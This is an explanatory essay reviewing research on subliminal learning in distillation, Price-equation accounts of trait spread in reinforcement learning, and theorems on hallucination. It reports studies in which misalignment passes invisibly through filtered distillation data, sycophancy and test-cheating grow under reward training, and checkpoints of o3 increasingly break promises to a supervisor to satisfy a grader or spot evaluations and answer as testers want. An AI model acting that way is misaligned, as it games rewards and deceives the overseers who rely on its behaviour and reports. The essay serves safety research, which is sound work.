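In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often do this to get a small model to perform nearly as well as a large one. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up traits that seem unrelated to the outputs it imitates. They called this subliminal learning.

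Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran a version of the main experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. A teacher with a hidden preference for cats continued sequences of numbers, and a fresh copy of the model, the student, was fine-tuned on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose cats 91.1% of the time. The original model chose cats 3.1% of the time, and a student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers did so 2.9% of the time.

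The trait could be misalignment rather than a fondness for cats. A developer who trains on a misaligned model's outputs might filter out every harmful sentence and still pass on the misalignment. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, other language models couldn't identify the trait from the data.

Cloud and colleagues also tested a much simpler case, using a small network with ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and a few spare ones. Two copies of the network, a teacher and a student, start with the same random weights. The teacher learns to classify digits with the ten main outputs, and its spare outputs change too because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student then learns to match only the teacher's spare outputs, using images of random noise rather than digits. After this training, it can classify many digits.

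### The one-step proof

Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, starting from the weights it shares with the student. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output on the distillation data changes when each parameter changes slightly. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. Suppose the student minimizes half the squared difference. Its first step of gradient descent is then

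student's step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To find out whether this step goes the teacher's way, take its inner product with Δ, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The inner product is positive when two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Here it is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

This is a sum of squares times a positive number, so it can't be negative. If the teacher took a single gradient step on its own loss, Δ points in the direction of steepest descent for that loss, so a small enough student step also lowers the teacher's loss unless JΔ is zero. The proof makes no assumption about what the distillation data is about, which is why it seems to explain how a student trained on numbers can acquire its teacher's love of cats.

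The result is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't guarantee that every parameter moves toward the teacher's. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the teacher's training raised both by 1. The output on the distillation data is the first parameter minus 0.9 times the second, so the teacher's output rose by 0.1. The student's step is proportional to (0.1, −0.09), and its inner product with the teacher's update, (1, 1), is 0.01. That is positive, as the theorem requires, but the student's second parameter has moved away from the teacher's. A trait that depended only on that parameter would get weaker in the student.

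The proof requires plain gradient descent on all the weights, and changing the training method can reverse even the guaranteed sign. If the second parameter has twice the learning rate of the first, the step becomes (0.1, −0.18) and the inner product is −0.08. If the first parameter is frozen instead, it is −0.09.

The proof also requires shared starting weights, because otherwise Δ and J describe different networks. It shows only that shared weights are sufficient for a push in the right direction, and does not settle whether transfer can happen without them.

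### Many steps in the digit classifier

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked whether the alignment lasts beyond the first step. At each of the student's 300 or so steps, they compared the gradient of the matching loss with the gradient of the digit-classification loss, which the student never trains on. Across 100 runs, the two gradients had a positive inner product on 78% of steps.

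The average cosine between the two gradients was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But the network has about 270,000 parameters, and the cosine between two random directions in a space that large typically has a magnitude of about 0.002 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A bias of 0.0075 that persists for hundreds of steps can therefore matter.

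Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each matching gradient that also lowered the classification loss. The student's accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, which is chance level, though it still matched the teacher's spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the effect accumulates over many small reductions in classification loss, but weaker evidence about why the matching gradients tend to reduce that loss. Preventing every step from lowering the classification loss to first order should hurt accuracy whatever caused the alignment. The edit was also one-sided, because they left gradients unchanged when these would have raised the classification loss.

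Comparing students with different starting weights tests the theorem's explanation more directly. In Li and colleagues' version of the experiment, students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for students that didn't, whose alignment stayed near zero throughout training. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect in a digit classifier by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, the optimizer that the proof assumes.

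Li and colleagues tried to extend the proof to many steps. They used a kernel, related to the neural tangent kernel, that measures how a training step on the spare outputs for one image changes the digit outputs for another. If teacher and student each take one step on one example, the combined effect has the form MMᵀ, which again has a guaranteed sign. For longer training, they split the effect into three parts. One keeps the guaranteed sign, another comes from changes in the network since the start, and the third from interference between training examples.

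They accept that the second and third parts may dominate at any given step, but assume that these average out to zero over time. Their account of long training depends mostly on this assumption, which they don't prove. The account is plausible and fits the weak but persistent alignment that Kitkana and Arora report, but the abstract describes it as a guarantee.

The kernel account also implies that more spare outputs should help, up to a point, and that random noise should work better than real digit images. Li and colleagues observed both patterns in their experiments, but they had set out to explain them, so the results are weaker evidence than successful out-of-sample predictions would be.

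None of this determines how large the effect will be. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, estimate the part of the teacher's change that a student could recover from the outputs it sees:

visible part of Δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹JΔ

Here, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. In the two-parameter example with λ = 0, the visible part is about (0.055, −0.050), compared with the teacher's (1, 1). A student can therefore match the teacher's outputs perfectly on the distillation data after moving very little of the way toward the teacher.

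Zhang and Chen tested this idea with a poisoned teacher that had learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. Student and teacher started from the same clean model, and the student learned only from the teacher's outputs on handwritten digits. Two convolutional networks passed on essentially none of the confusion, a small ordinary network about 41%, and a quantum neural network, whose adjustable parameters control operations on quantum bits, about 95%. The visible share of the relevant change was close to 0 for the convolutional networks, 0.11 for the small ordinary network and 0.73 for the quantum network. It therefore put the architectures in the right order, whereas the one-step theorem has the same conclusion for all of them.

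In a separate experiment with spare outputs, Zhang and Chen found that students did worse when the teacher had moved very far from the shared weights. The proof's linear approximation should fail there, so this result also fits the theorem.

The theorem deserves considerable weight as an explanation of subliminal learning in the small classifier. Its assumptions don't hold over hundreds of training steps, but the mechanism it describes can be measured in the real network, disappears when the starting weights differ, and accounts for most of the effect.

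### What changes in a language model

In most of the number experiments on language models, the teacher is the student's own base model with a hidden instruction, such as "You love cats." The instruction doesn't change the teacher's weights, so Δ is zero and the theorem doesn't predict that any preference will be transmitted. But the instruction does change the teacher's numbers, and a student trained on them can learn the preference. To apply the theorem, someone would first have to show that the instruction acts like a small change in the weights.

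The usual training method departs from the proof in two more ways. The first is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, r is the rank (the number of columns in B), and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 12.8 million numbers. LoRA with rank 8 adjusts about 57,000, which limits the directions in which the student's weights can change.

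The second is an adaptive optimizer, usually Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. If one parameter's gradient is steadily 100 and another's is steadily 0.01, plain gradient descent moves the first parameter 10,000 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both about equally. Like the doubled learning rate in the two-parameter example, this rescaling can reverse the sign that the theorem guarantees.

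Blank and colleagues tested both departures from the proof's conditions, LoRA and Adam, on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Students trained with both acquired the teacher's preference, but they didn't acquire it under full fine-tuning, or under plain gradient descent, even when the researchers tuned the learning rate to reach a similar final loss. The effect therefore appeared only when training violated the proof's conditions.

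### Learning a steering vector

Blank and colleagues offer a different explanation of subliminal learning in language models. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour, such as talking like a pirate.

The researchers averaged the model's activations with and without the instruction to love cats, and took the difference as the teacher's vector. They then measured how fine-tuning had shifted the student's activations on the same prompts, and took that shift as the student's vector. The two vectors pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, the students gained almost no preference for cats. Undoing the shift along the student's vector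 removed more than half of the student's preference.

This explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, a student learned to prefer an animal only if the teacher's vector could steer the original model towards it. For the four animals where steering had no effect, subliminal learning also failed. The one-step theorem gives no reason to expect this difference between animals.

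In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found further support by using a steering vector to create the teacher's bias. The student learned the vector itself, in the same layers where they had applied it to the teacher.

The steering explanation and the theorem share a central idea. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations is the same as changing the layer's bias, the constant it adds to its output. A hidden instruction that acts like a steering vector therefore acts like a change in the weights. Blank and colleagues found that the gradients from the teacher's numbers had a small but consistent component along the teacher's steering vector, much like the alignment in the classifier.

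Training doesn't always achieve what the gradient suggests, though. Blank and colleagues report that a few LoRA parameters have such large gradients that, in plain gradient descent, they outweigh the component along the teacher's vector. Adam shrinks the steps for those parameters. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled explanation of why this scaling is necessary, and that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect. The vector also doesn't explain the classifier, where a student that could change only its biases learned almost nothing.

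### Conflicting results on the conditions

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) tied the effect more closely to LoRA. The researchers trained Qwen students at many ranks. When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the students mentioned wolves in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% for the original model. The effect disappeared when the researchers used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

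The effect also depended heavily on wording. The rank-32 student had seen Qwen's default instruction, which gives the model's name and maker, throughout fine-tuning. When the instruction was removed for testing, the student's rate dropped from 50% to 13%. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by switching on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen". The preference can apparently become tied to a word that appears in both training and testing.

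By October, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) had shown transfer in Pythia-160M, a small language model, using plain gradient descent with full fine-tuning. Gradient descent required a much higher learning rate than Adam did. The paper also tested pairs of models with different starting weights.

| Experiment | Plain gradient descent | Full fine-tuning | Different starting weights |
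|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifiers (Blank and colleagues; Li and colleagues) | Transfer | Transfer | No transfer |
| Language models, 7–8 billion parameters (Blank and colleagues) | No transfer | No transfer | No transfer |
| Qwen and Gemma (Nief and colleagues) | Transfer with a tuned learning rate | No transfer | Not a focus of the study |
| Pythia-160M (Tang and colleagues) | Transfer | Transfer | Weak transfer |

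Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result with plain gradient descent from Nief and colleagues' setting. Tang and colleagues showed that LoRA and Adam aren't necessary in general, but their model is more than 40 times smaller than the ones Blank and colleagues used, and it is a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Blank and colleagues' negative results may hold for larger chat models, or their experiments may have missed the right learning rate.

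The results on starting weights conflict with a common reading of the theorem. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and their median increase was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% of students did, and their median increase was 0.8 points. This effect is much weaker, but Tang and colleagues' statistical test shows that it is far more than chance would produce.

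This result contradicts the inference that unshared weights prevent transfer, but not the proof itself, which covers only models with shared weights. Even within a single training run, having the same weights didn't always produce the strongest transfer. Numbers from a teacher based on one early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) affected later checkpoints more than the one the teacher came from.

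Number frequencies may be part of the explanation. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher produced each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, these sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer between copies of the same model, even though the numbers no longer depended on the prompt or on one another. In OLMo, a larger model, they kept only 5–36%. A signal in the frequencies might transfer to a different model more easily than one that depends on the exact weights.

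### Noise as the carrier

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) asked whether the link between animals and numbers has any meaning. A teacher that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Or the link might be an accident of the weights, unrelated to anything the model has learned about cats.

In one experiment, researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful connections between outputs but could create new accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This fits the one-step theorem, which requires only shared weights, even if the connections between outputs are meaningless.

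To explain the pattern, Hadley and Gultepe treat the teacher as essentially a random network when it writes numbers, which drastically simplifies a trained language model. They tried only one way of adding noise, on two models, and acknowledge that noise may not be the driving factor in the original models. Noise might also make a model's preferences easier for any kind of training to shift.

Hadley and Gultepe also disagree with Blank and colleagues about steering vectors. Hadley and Gultepe found that a student of a steered teacher learned the vector, but a student of a teacher with a hidden instruction didn't. However, Blank and colleagues compared the student with the shift that the instruction causes while the model writes numbers, whereas Hadley and Gultepe used a vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", and a student could match the first without matching the second.

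Another experiment by Hadley and Gultepe is harder to reconcile. They froze the student's weights and trained only a steering vector on the numbers. This worked even better than LoRA when the teacher was steered, but failed when the teacher had an instruction instead. The steered version comes closest of these language-model experiments to the theorem's setting, because the teacher and student start from the same point and differ only in a vector that the student can learn. It remains unclear whether one vector is usually enough for teachers with instructions.

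### What the finding owes to the proof

The evidence that language models learn subliminally comes from comparisons with control students, such as 91.1% against 2.9% in Li and colleagues' experiment. An error in the proof wouldn't change those results. If that evidence already makes a reader 99% sure that the students picked up the preference from the teacher's numbers, a theorem can add at most one percentage point to the reader's confidence.

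Experiments show that traits pass inconsistently between copies of a model. The theorem could have added more to a general claim that they pass whatever the trait or data, but these results contradict that claim. Nief and colleagues found no transfer of a preference for dolphins at any LoRA rank, although teacher and student were copies of the same model. The theorem is compatible with this result, because a step in the right direction can be too small to notice, but it gives no way to predict how transfer would differ between dolphins and wolves. It should therefore change a reader's expectations very little about a language model fine-tuned with LoRA and Adam on data from a teacher with a hidden instruction.

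Treating the theorem's sufficient condition as a necessary one could also lead to bad safety decisions. A developer might conclude that distilling from a different base model prevents subliminal transfer. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this would greatly reduce the risk but not remove it when the student trains on number sequences. It may help less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a common form of distillation. In that setting, they found that transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student shared a base model.

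Some of that transfer is easier to explain, because the probabilities cover animal names even when the text never mentions an animal. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training loss, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model. A developer who filters only the text would miss the animal-name probabilities, whichever base model the teacher came from.

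## Equations for how traits spread in reinforcement learning

In the subliminal learning experiments, student models picked up traits from another model's outputs, whereas in reinforcement learning (RL) a model learns from its own outputs. The reward may depend on only one property, such as whether an answer is correct, but a rewarded output has many other properties, and training makes the whole output more likely. A model rewarded for correct arithmetic might also become more flattering, more long-winded or more willing to cheat. Safety researchers would like to predict which of these traits will grow.

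In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) applied George Price's 1970 equation for natural selection to language models. They call a trait a hitchhiker if training makes it more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it. Animal breeders see a similar effect. Beginning in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

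### The Price equation

Give each possible output a trait score s, for example 1 if it opens with a compliment to the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. This ratio corresponds to relative fitness in biology, and its average is always 1. The average trait score then changes by

Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

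where the averages use the old probabilities. The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is the average of ω × s minus the average of ω times the average of s. It is positive when the outputs that gain probability tend to have the trait. Biologists call this term selection. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the trait score of an output itself.

For example, suppose a maths question has four possible answers and we train a model for one step. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whether or not it includes a compliment.

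| Answer | Reward | s | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with compliment | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.39 |
| Correct, no compliment | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| Wrong, with compliment | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Wrong, no compliment | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The share of answers with a compliment rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The average of ω × s is 0.30 × 1.3 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.55. Subtracting the product of their averages, 1 × 0.50, gives a covariance of 0.05, which equals the full increase. Compliments spread because three-quarters of the correct answers happened to include one, compared with a third of the wrong answers.

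Transmission is zero here because whether a text is a compliment doesn't depend on which version of the model writes it. Transmission can matter for traits inside the model, such as how strongly a text activates some internal feature, because training can change the activations that the same text produces.

### An identity holds whatever the cause

When the trait scores stay fixed, the proof takes two lines. Multiplying an output's old probability by ω gives its new one, so the new average of s is the old average of ω × s. Subtracting the old average of s leaves the covariance of ω and s, because the average of ω is 1. The proof doesn't involve rewards, gradients or learning. It assumes only that no output goes from zero probability to a positive one, which holds for language models because they give every sequence of tokens some probability.

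Suppose the reward had instead ignored correctness and depended only on compliments, so that ω was 1.1 for answers with a compliment and 0.9 for the others. The share of compliments again rises to 0.55, and the covariance is again 0.05. A developer would want to know whether the reward was working as intended with a side effect, as in the first case, or was badly broken, as in the second, but can't tell from the covariance.

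The Price equation is an accounting identity, like the rule that a bank balance changes by deposits minus withdrawals. Unusually for a theorem in an AI safety paper, it has almost no gap between its assumptions and real training. But it still provides almost no evidence, because its two sides are equal whatever happens in training.

### What the agreement with data tested

Soubki and colleagues first trained a toy policy, a table of probabilities for 16 actions on each of 512 prompts. They used GRPO, a common RL method that samples a group of outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A hidden quality determined how likely each action was to earn a reward. The trait itself did not affect the reward, but it rose during training when the researchers made it more common among high-quality actions and fell when they made it less common among them. The curve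 from the Price equation overlapped the measured one. The researchers could compute every term exactly for a table this small, so a gap between the curves would have meant a bug in the code.

A language model has too many possible outputs to list, so the researchers had to estimate the covariance from samples. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint in each prompt, such as "Another person suggested D." Only correct answers earned a reward. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong answer.

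When the hints were 50% accurate, one of three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint. Two of three did at 75% accuracy, and two of three at 90%. At 10% and 25%, and without hints, the effect stayed near zero. In every condition, the Price equation's estimate, averaged over the three runs, ended within 0.016 of the measured change.

This agreement is evidence that the sampling worked. It could have failed if, for example, one step raised an output's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. A sample of 1,000 outputs from before the step would miss that output about 90% of the time, and the estimate would then leave out the change. But the agreement isn't evidence about why sycophancy spread, because an identity holds whether or not it spreads. At 75%, for example, two runs became almost completely sycophantic and the third didn't.

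The estimates also require the probabilities after each update, so nobody can compute the estimates in advance. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the equation accounts for changes that have already happened and doesn't forecast them, though the paper often calls the estimates predictions.

Sycophancy probably spread in the hint experiment for a different reason than the trait did in the toy one. A model that is bad at arithmetic earns more reward by copying a hint that is right 90% of the time. When the hint was right only 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options, sycophancy didn't spread. So the model seems to have learned a shortcut to the reward, whereas the trait in the toy policy only accompanied good actions. Changing the accuracy of the hints would change how much reward the shortcut earns, but there is no equivalent remedy for a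 trait that merely accompanies good answers.

Biologists use experiments to test whether a trait causes success or only accompanies it. Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some male widowbirds and glued the feathers onto others, and the males with longer tails had more mating success. This suggests that a longer tail does cause success, at least in mating, although Soubki and colleagues use the widowbird's tail as an example of a trait that doesn't.

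Another of their results is more informative because it could easily have come out differently. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into more interpretable parts, to extract 32,768 features from one layer of Qwen3.5-2B-Base. Before training, they picked 15 features to track: the five most positively correlated with reward, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They froze the model up to that layer to keep transmission at zero. Over 20 updates on school maths problems, the positively correlated features generally became more active, the negatively correlated ones generally became less active, and the other five changed little.

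The Price estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes, which again checks the sampling. The correlations with reward, by contrast, predicted the direction of change, but not its size. The features levelled off after about three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving.

### Adding a constant that can be wrong

To forecast a trait, a theory has to specify what ω will be. The simplest assumption is that an output gains probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average:

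ω = 1 + c × (reward − average reward)

The constant c sets the speed. This is a step-by-step version of the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. If p is the share of outputs with a trait, then

change in p = c × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

In the example, answers with a compliment earn 0.6 on average and the others earn 0.2, so the first step changes the share by c × 0.25 × 0.4. The measured change was 0.05, which gives c = 0.5. With this value, the replicator equation predicts that the next step will take the share from 0.55 to 0.602. If the share turns out to be 0.56 or 0.70, the replicator equation is wrong about this model, but the Price equation fits all three possible results.

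Under the replicator equation, outputs with the same reward always have the same ω, so correct answers with a compliment will continue to outnumber correct answers without one by three to one. Once wrong answers have disappeared, the share of compliments should level off at 75%.

The replicator equation can also help with choosing a remedy. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output has an undesirable trait. In the example, outputs with compliments get 0.4 more reward on average, so the replicator equation predicts that a penalty of 0.4 would stop compliments from spreading at the first step. The Price equation can't provide this number, because ω for the run with the penalty is unknown until someone does that run.

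The simple version doesn't hold in real training because a training step on one output also changes the probability of similar outputs, much as the neural tangent kernel describes. If reinforcing some compliments makes all compliments more likely, their share could go well past 75%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a replicator-like equation for language models, with a kernel for these side effects and a noise term. But the kernel can change at every step, so a constant fitted early in a run may be wrong later.

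*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives a good example of a forecast that could prove wrong, though it concerns behaviour that the reward does target. GRPO learns nothing from a group of outputs that all get the same reward, so a rare behaviour can't start to grow until some group contains a success. The chance of that can be calculated before training from the base model's success rate. For instance, if one output in 1,000 succeeds, a group of 8 has about a 0.8% chance of containing a success, so about 8 in 1,000 groups should contain one. In a study that included 210 runs, the expected number of groups with a success predicted in which runs the behaviour would start to grow.

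The forecast failed when the same problems came up repeatedly. With the number of groups held constant, it implied that about 6 runs in 10 would take off however often each problem appeared. That was right when the model saw each problem once or four times, but all 10 runs took off when it saw each problem 32 times, as did all 10 at 64 times. If the true chance were 60%, all runs in a set of 10 would take off only about 0.6% of the time. The threshold also depended on the training recipe, since runs with a lower learning rate needed two to three times as many successful groups.

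A constant fitted on small runs may also not hold for much larger ones. Each of Soubki and colleagues' hint runs trained on 12,800 outputs. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the RL stage for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, generated over 100 million outputs in four weeks, nearly 8,000 times as many.

### Varied training and general strategies

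Safety researchers are particularly interested in reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward and does that, even if its developers wanted something else. Training on rewards doesn't have to produce such a model, as Turner argued when criticizing his own power-seeking theorems. A theory of how traits spread might show when training does produce one.

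Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to quantify the training pressures that make traits more common. Most arguments about these pressures have so far been qualitative. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

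An example with invented numbers shows why this might be true. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training steps equally among some number of environments. The model practices a local trick only in the one environment where it works. It practices a general strategy the same amount there, and every step in any other environment adds the equivalent of 0.2 steps of practice.

| Environments | Practice for each local trick | Practice for the general strategy in each environment |
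|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,080 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,008 |

With 1,000 environments, the model gets hardly any practice at the local tricks, but still gets about a fifth as much practice at the general strategy as it would with a single environment. This conclusion depends on the general strategy transferring better between environments than the local tricks do. If learning one local trick helped equally with the others, the tricks would develop as quickly as the general strategy.

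*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, explores the same idea with a more detailed toy model. Each output either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and the AI being trained has a separate skill level for each approach in each environment. A skill improves faster the more often the AI uses that approach, and both the skills and the habit of reasoning about reward transfer partly between environments. In the post's simulations, more environments led to more reward-seeking if reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the alternatives. With enough different environments, reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

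The post calls several of its assumptions strong and unrealistic, including that getting better at one approach never helps with the other and that transfers simply add up. It also assumes that training continues until nothing changes, so it leaves out the trade-off in the table, where more environments mean less practice in each.

A preference for general strategies isn't necessarily harmful. A commenter on the post noted that arithmetic probably generalizes well too. A habit of working out what the user wants and doing it might also generalize well, and more variety could strengthen it as much as it strengthens reward-seeking. If the grader always rewards what the user wants, both habits can earn full reward. The theory could then predict which one will dominate only if they differ in some other way, such as how common each was before training.

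Apollo Research reports verifying the framework across RL pipelines and models. Insofar as these checks confirm that separate pressures add up to the measured change, they test the measurements, as in the hitchhiking study. The claim about variety could more easily be wrong, so it is more valuable to test. The obvious experiment is to train copies of one model for the same number of steps on 10, 100 or 1,000 environments, then measure reward-seeking in new ones. *Physics of RL* proposes similar experiments on simple models whose skills and transfer rates researchers can measure or set. According to the post, testing the theory on existing training runs would be "hopelessly difficult" because nobody could check the assumptions one at a time.

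### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides the best measurements of how reward-seeking changes during training. It studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from an existing RL run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically when the grader and developers agree, so the researchers created a conflict between the grader and developers. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

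| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the documents favoured completion | Broke it when they favoured honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Here "favoured" means what the grader rewards, according to the documents. Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as whether code should have double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's described preferences more, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents described a disagreement between two authorities that weren't graders, the results changed comparatively little during training. The trend is therefore unlikely to be only a result of later checkpoints absorbing documents more readily.

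The early checkpoint's figures are harder to interpret because both sets of documents lowered its rate of broken promises well below the original level. The researchers suspect that both sets made honesty more prominent, regardless of which side they assigned honesty to. Some models also recognized similar tests and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

The study is still good evidence that reward-seeking increased during this run, but it is a weak test of the prediction about variety. The late checkpoint had received more training than the early one, whereas the prediction compares equal amounts of training with different variety. Reward-seeking could have grown because the environments were varied, because it earned more reward in a few of them, as the replicator equation would predict even for a single environment, or because the model got better at working out what graders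 check. Suppose a reader is 50% confident in the prediction and thinks an increase during training was 80% likely if the prediction is right and 70% likely if it is wrong. Seeing the increase should raise their confidence to only 53%.

It was also not an out-of-sample prediction. Højmark and colleagues published their paper in July, more than four months before the framework appeared, and Apollo's Alexander Meinke co-wrote both papers.

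In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The documents about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. If training on flawed graders has such a large effect, a thousand environments with accurate graders might produce less reward-seeking than ten that reward cheating. Anyone testing the prediction about variety would therefore have to keep grader quality constant as the number of environments grows.

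## Proofs about hallucination and model collapse

Some readers have taken theorems about hallucination and model collapse as proof that these harms are unavoidable. A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood, and model collapse is a decline in quality when models train on the output of earlier models. Unlike the Price equation, these theorems rest on strong assumptions, and changing a single one can reverse the conclusion.

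### Facts missing from the training data

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. Their main example is who ate what for lunch, where and when. They assume ideal training data, with n independent documents that each contain at most one such fact and no falsehoods. The model writes without a prompt, and any false statement of this kind counts as a hallucination.

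The theorem also requires the model to be close to calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model assigns groups of statements roughly the same total probability as they have in the text it learned from.

Suppose that 200,000 of a million training documents contain a fact found in no other document. An estimator devised by Alan Turing takes this share, 20%, as the chance that the next document will contain a new fact. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen statements about 20% of its probability. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. The full result, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

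hallucination rate ≥ m − c − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

Here m is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, c is the miscalibration, and r is the ratio of true statements to false ones. With m = 0.2, c = 0, r = one in a million, δ = 0.01 and n = 1,000,000, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.0062, or about 19%.

The errors come from facts that are absent from the training data. Facts that appear there only once are used to estimate how many are absent, and the result does not imply that models get these single-appearance facts wrong.

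A model that only repeats facts from its training data never hallucinates. It gives unseen facts a probability of 0 when it should give them 20%, so c is at least 0.2 and the bound drops below zero. Kalai and Vempala warn that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can reduce hallucinations by making the model less calibrated. The bound also doesn't explain invented book and article references, since most real ones appear many times in the training data.

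### Generating and classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the analysis to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". They compare generating an answer with classifying one as valid or wrong. The classifier's test examples are half valid responses, drawn from the training distribution, and half random errors. The language model itself serves as the classifier: a response counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. They prove that

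error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − c

V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. The miscalibration c is now the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it classifies as valid and their total probability in the training distribution. For birthdays, E is 364, and V is 2 because the right date and "I don't know" are both valid. If the model misclassifies 15% of the test examples and c is 0.02, its error rate is at least 0.30 − 0.005 − 0.02, or about 27%.

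Two extreme models show how the inequality works. The first gives all 365 dates equal probability. Each date's probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and is wrong about the valid half of the examples. The bound is 99.5%, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

Suppose the second model always outputs "I don't know", although its training text gives the date 80% of the time. The classifier rejects the correct dates, which make up 40% of the test examples, and doubling this gives 0.8. But c is also 0.8, the difference between the model's rate of "I don't know" (100%) and the training text's (20%). The bound is slightly below zero, as it should be for a model that makes no errors.

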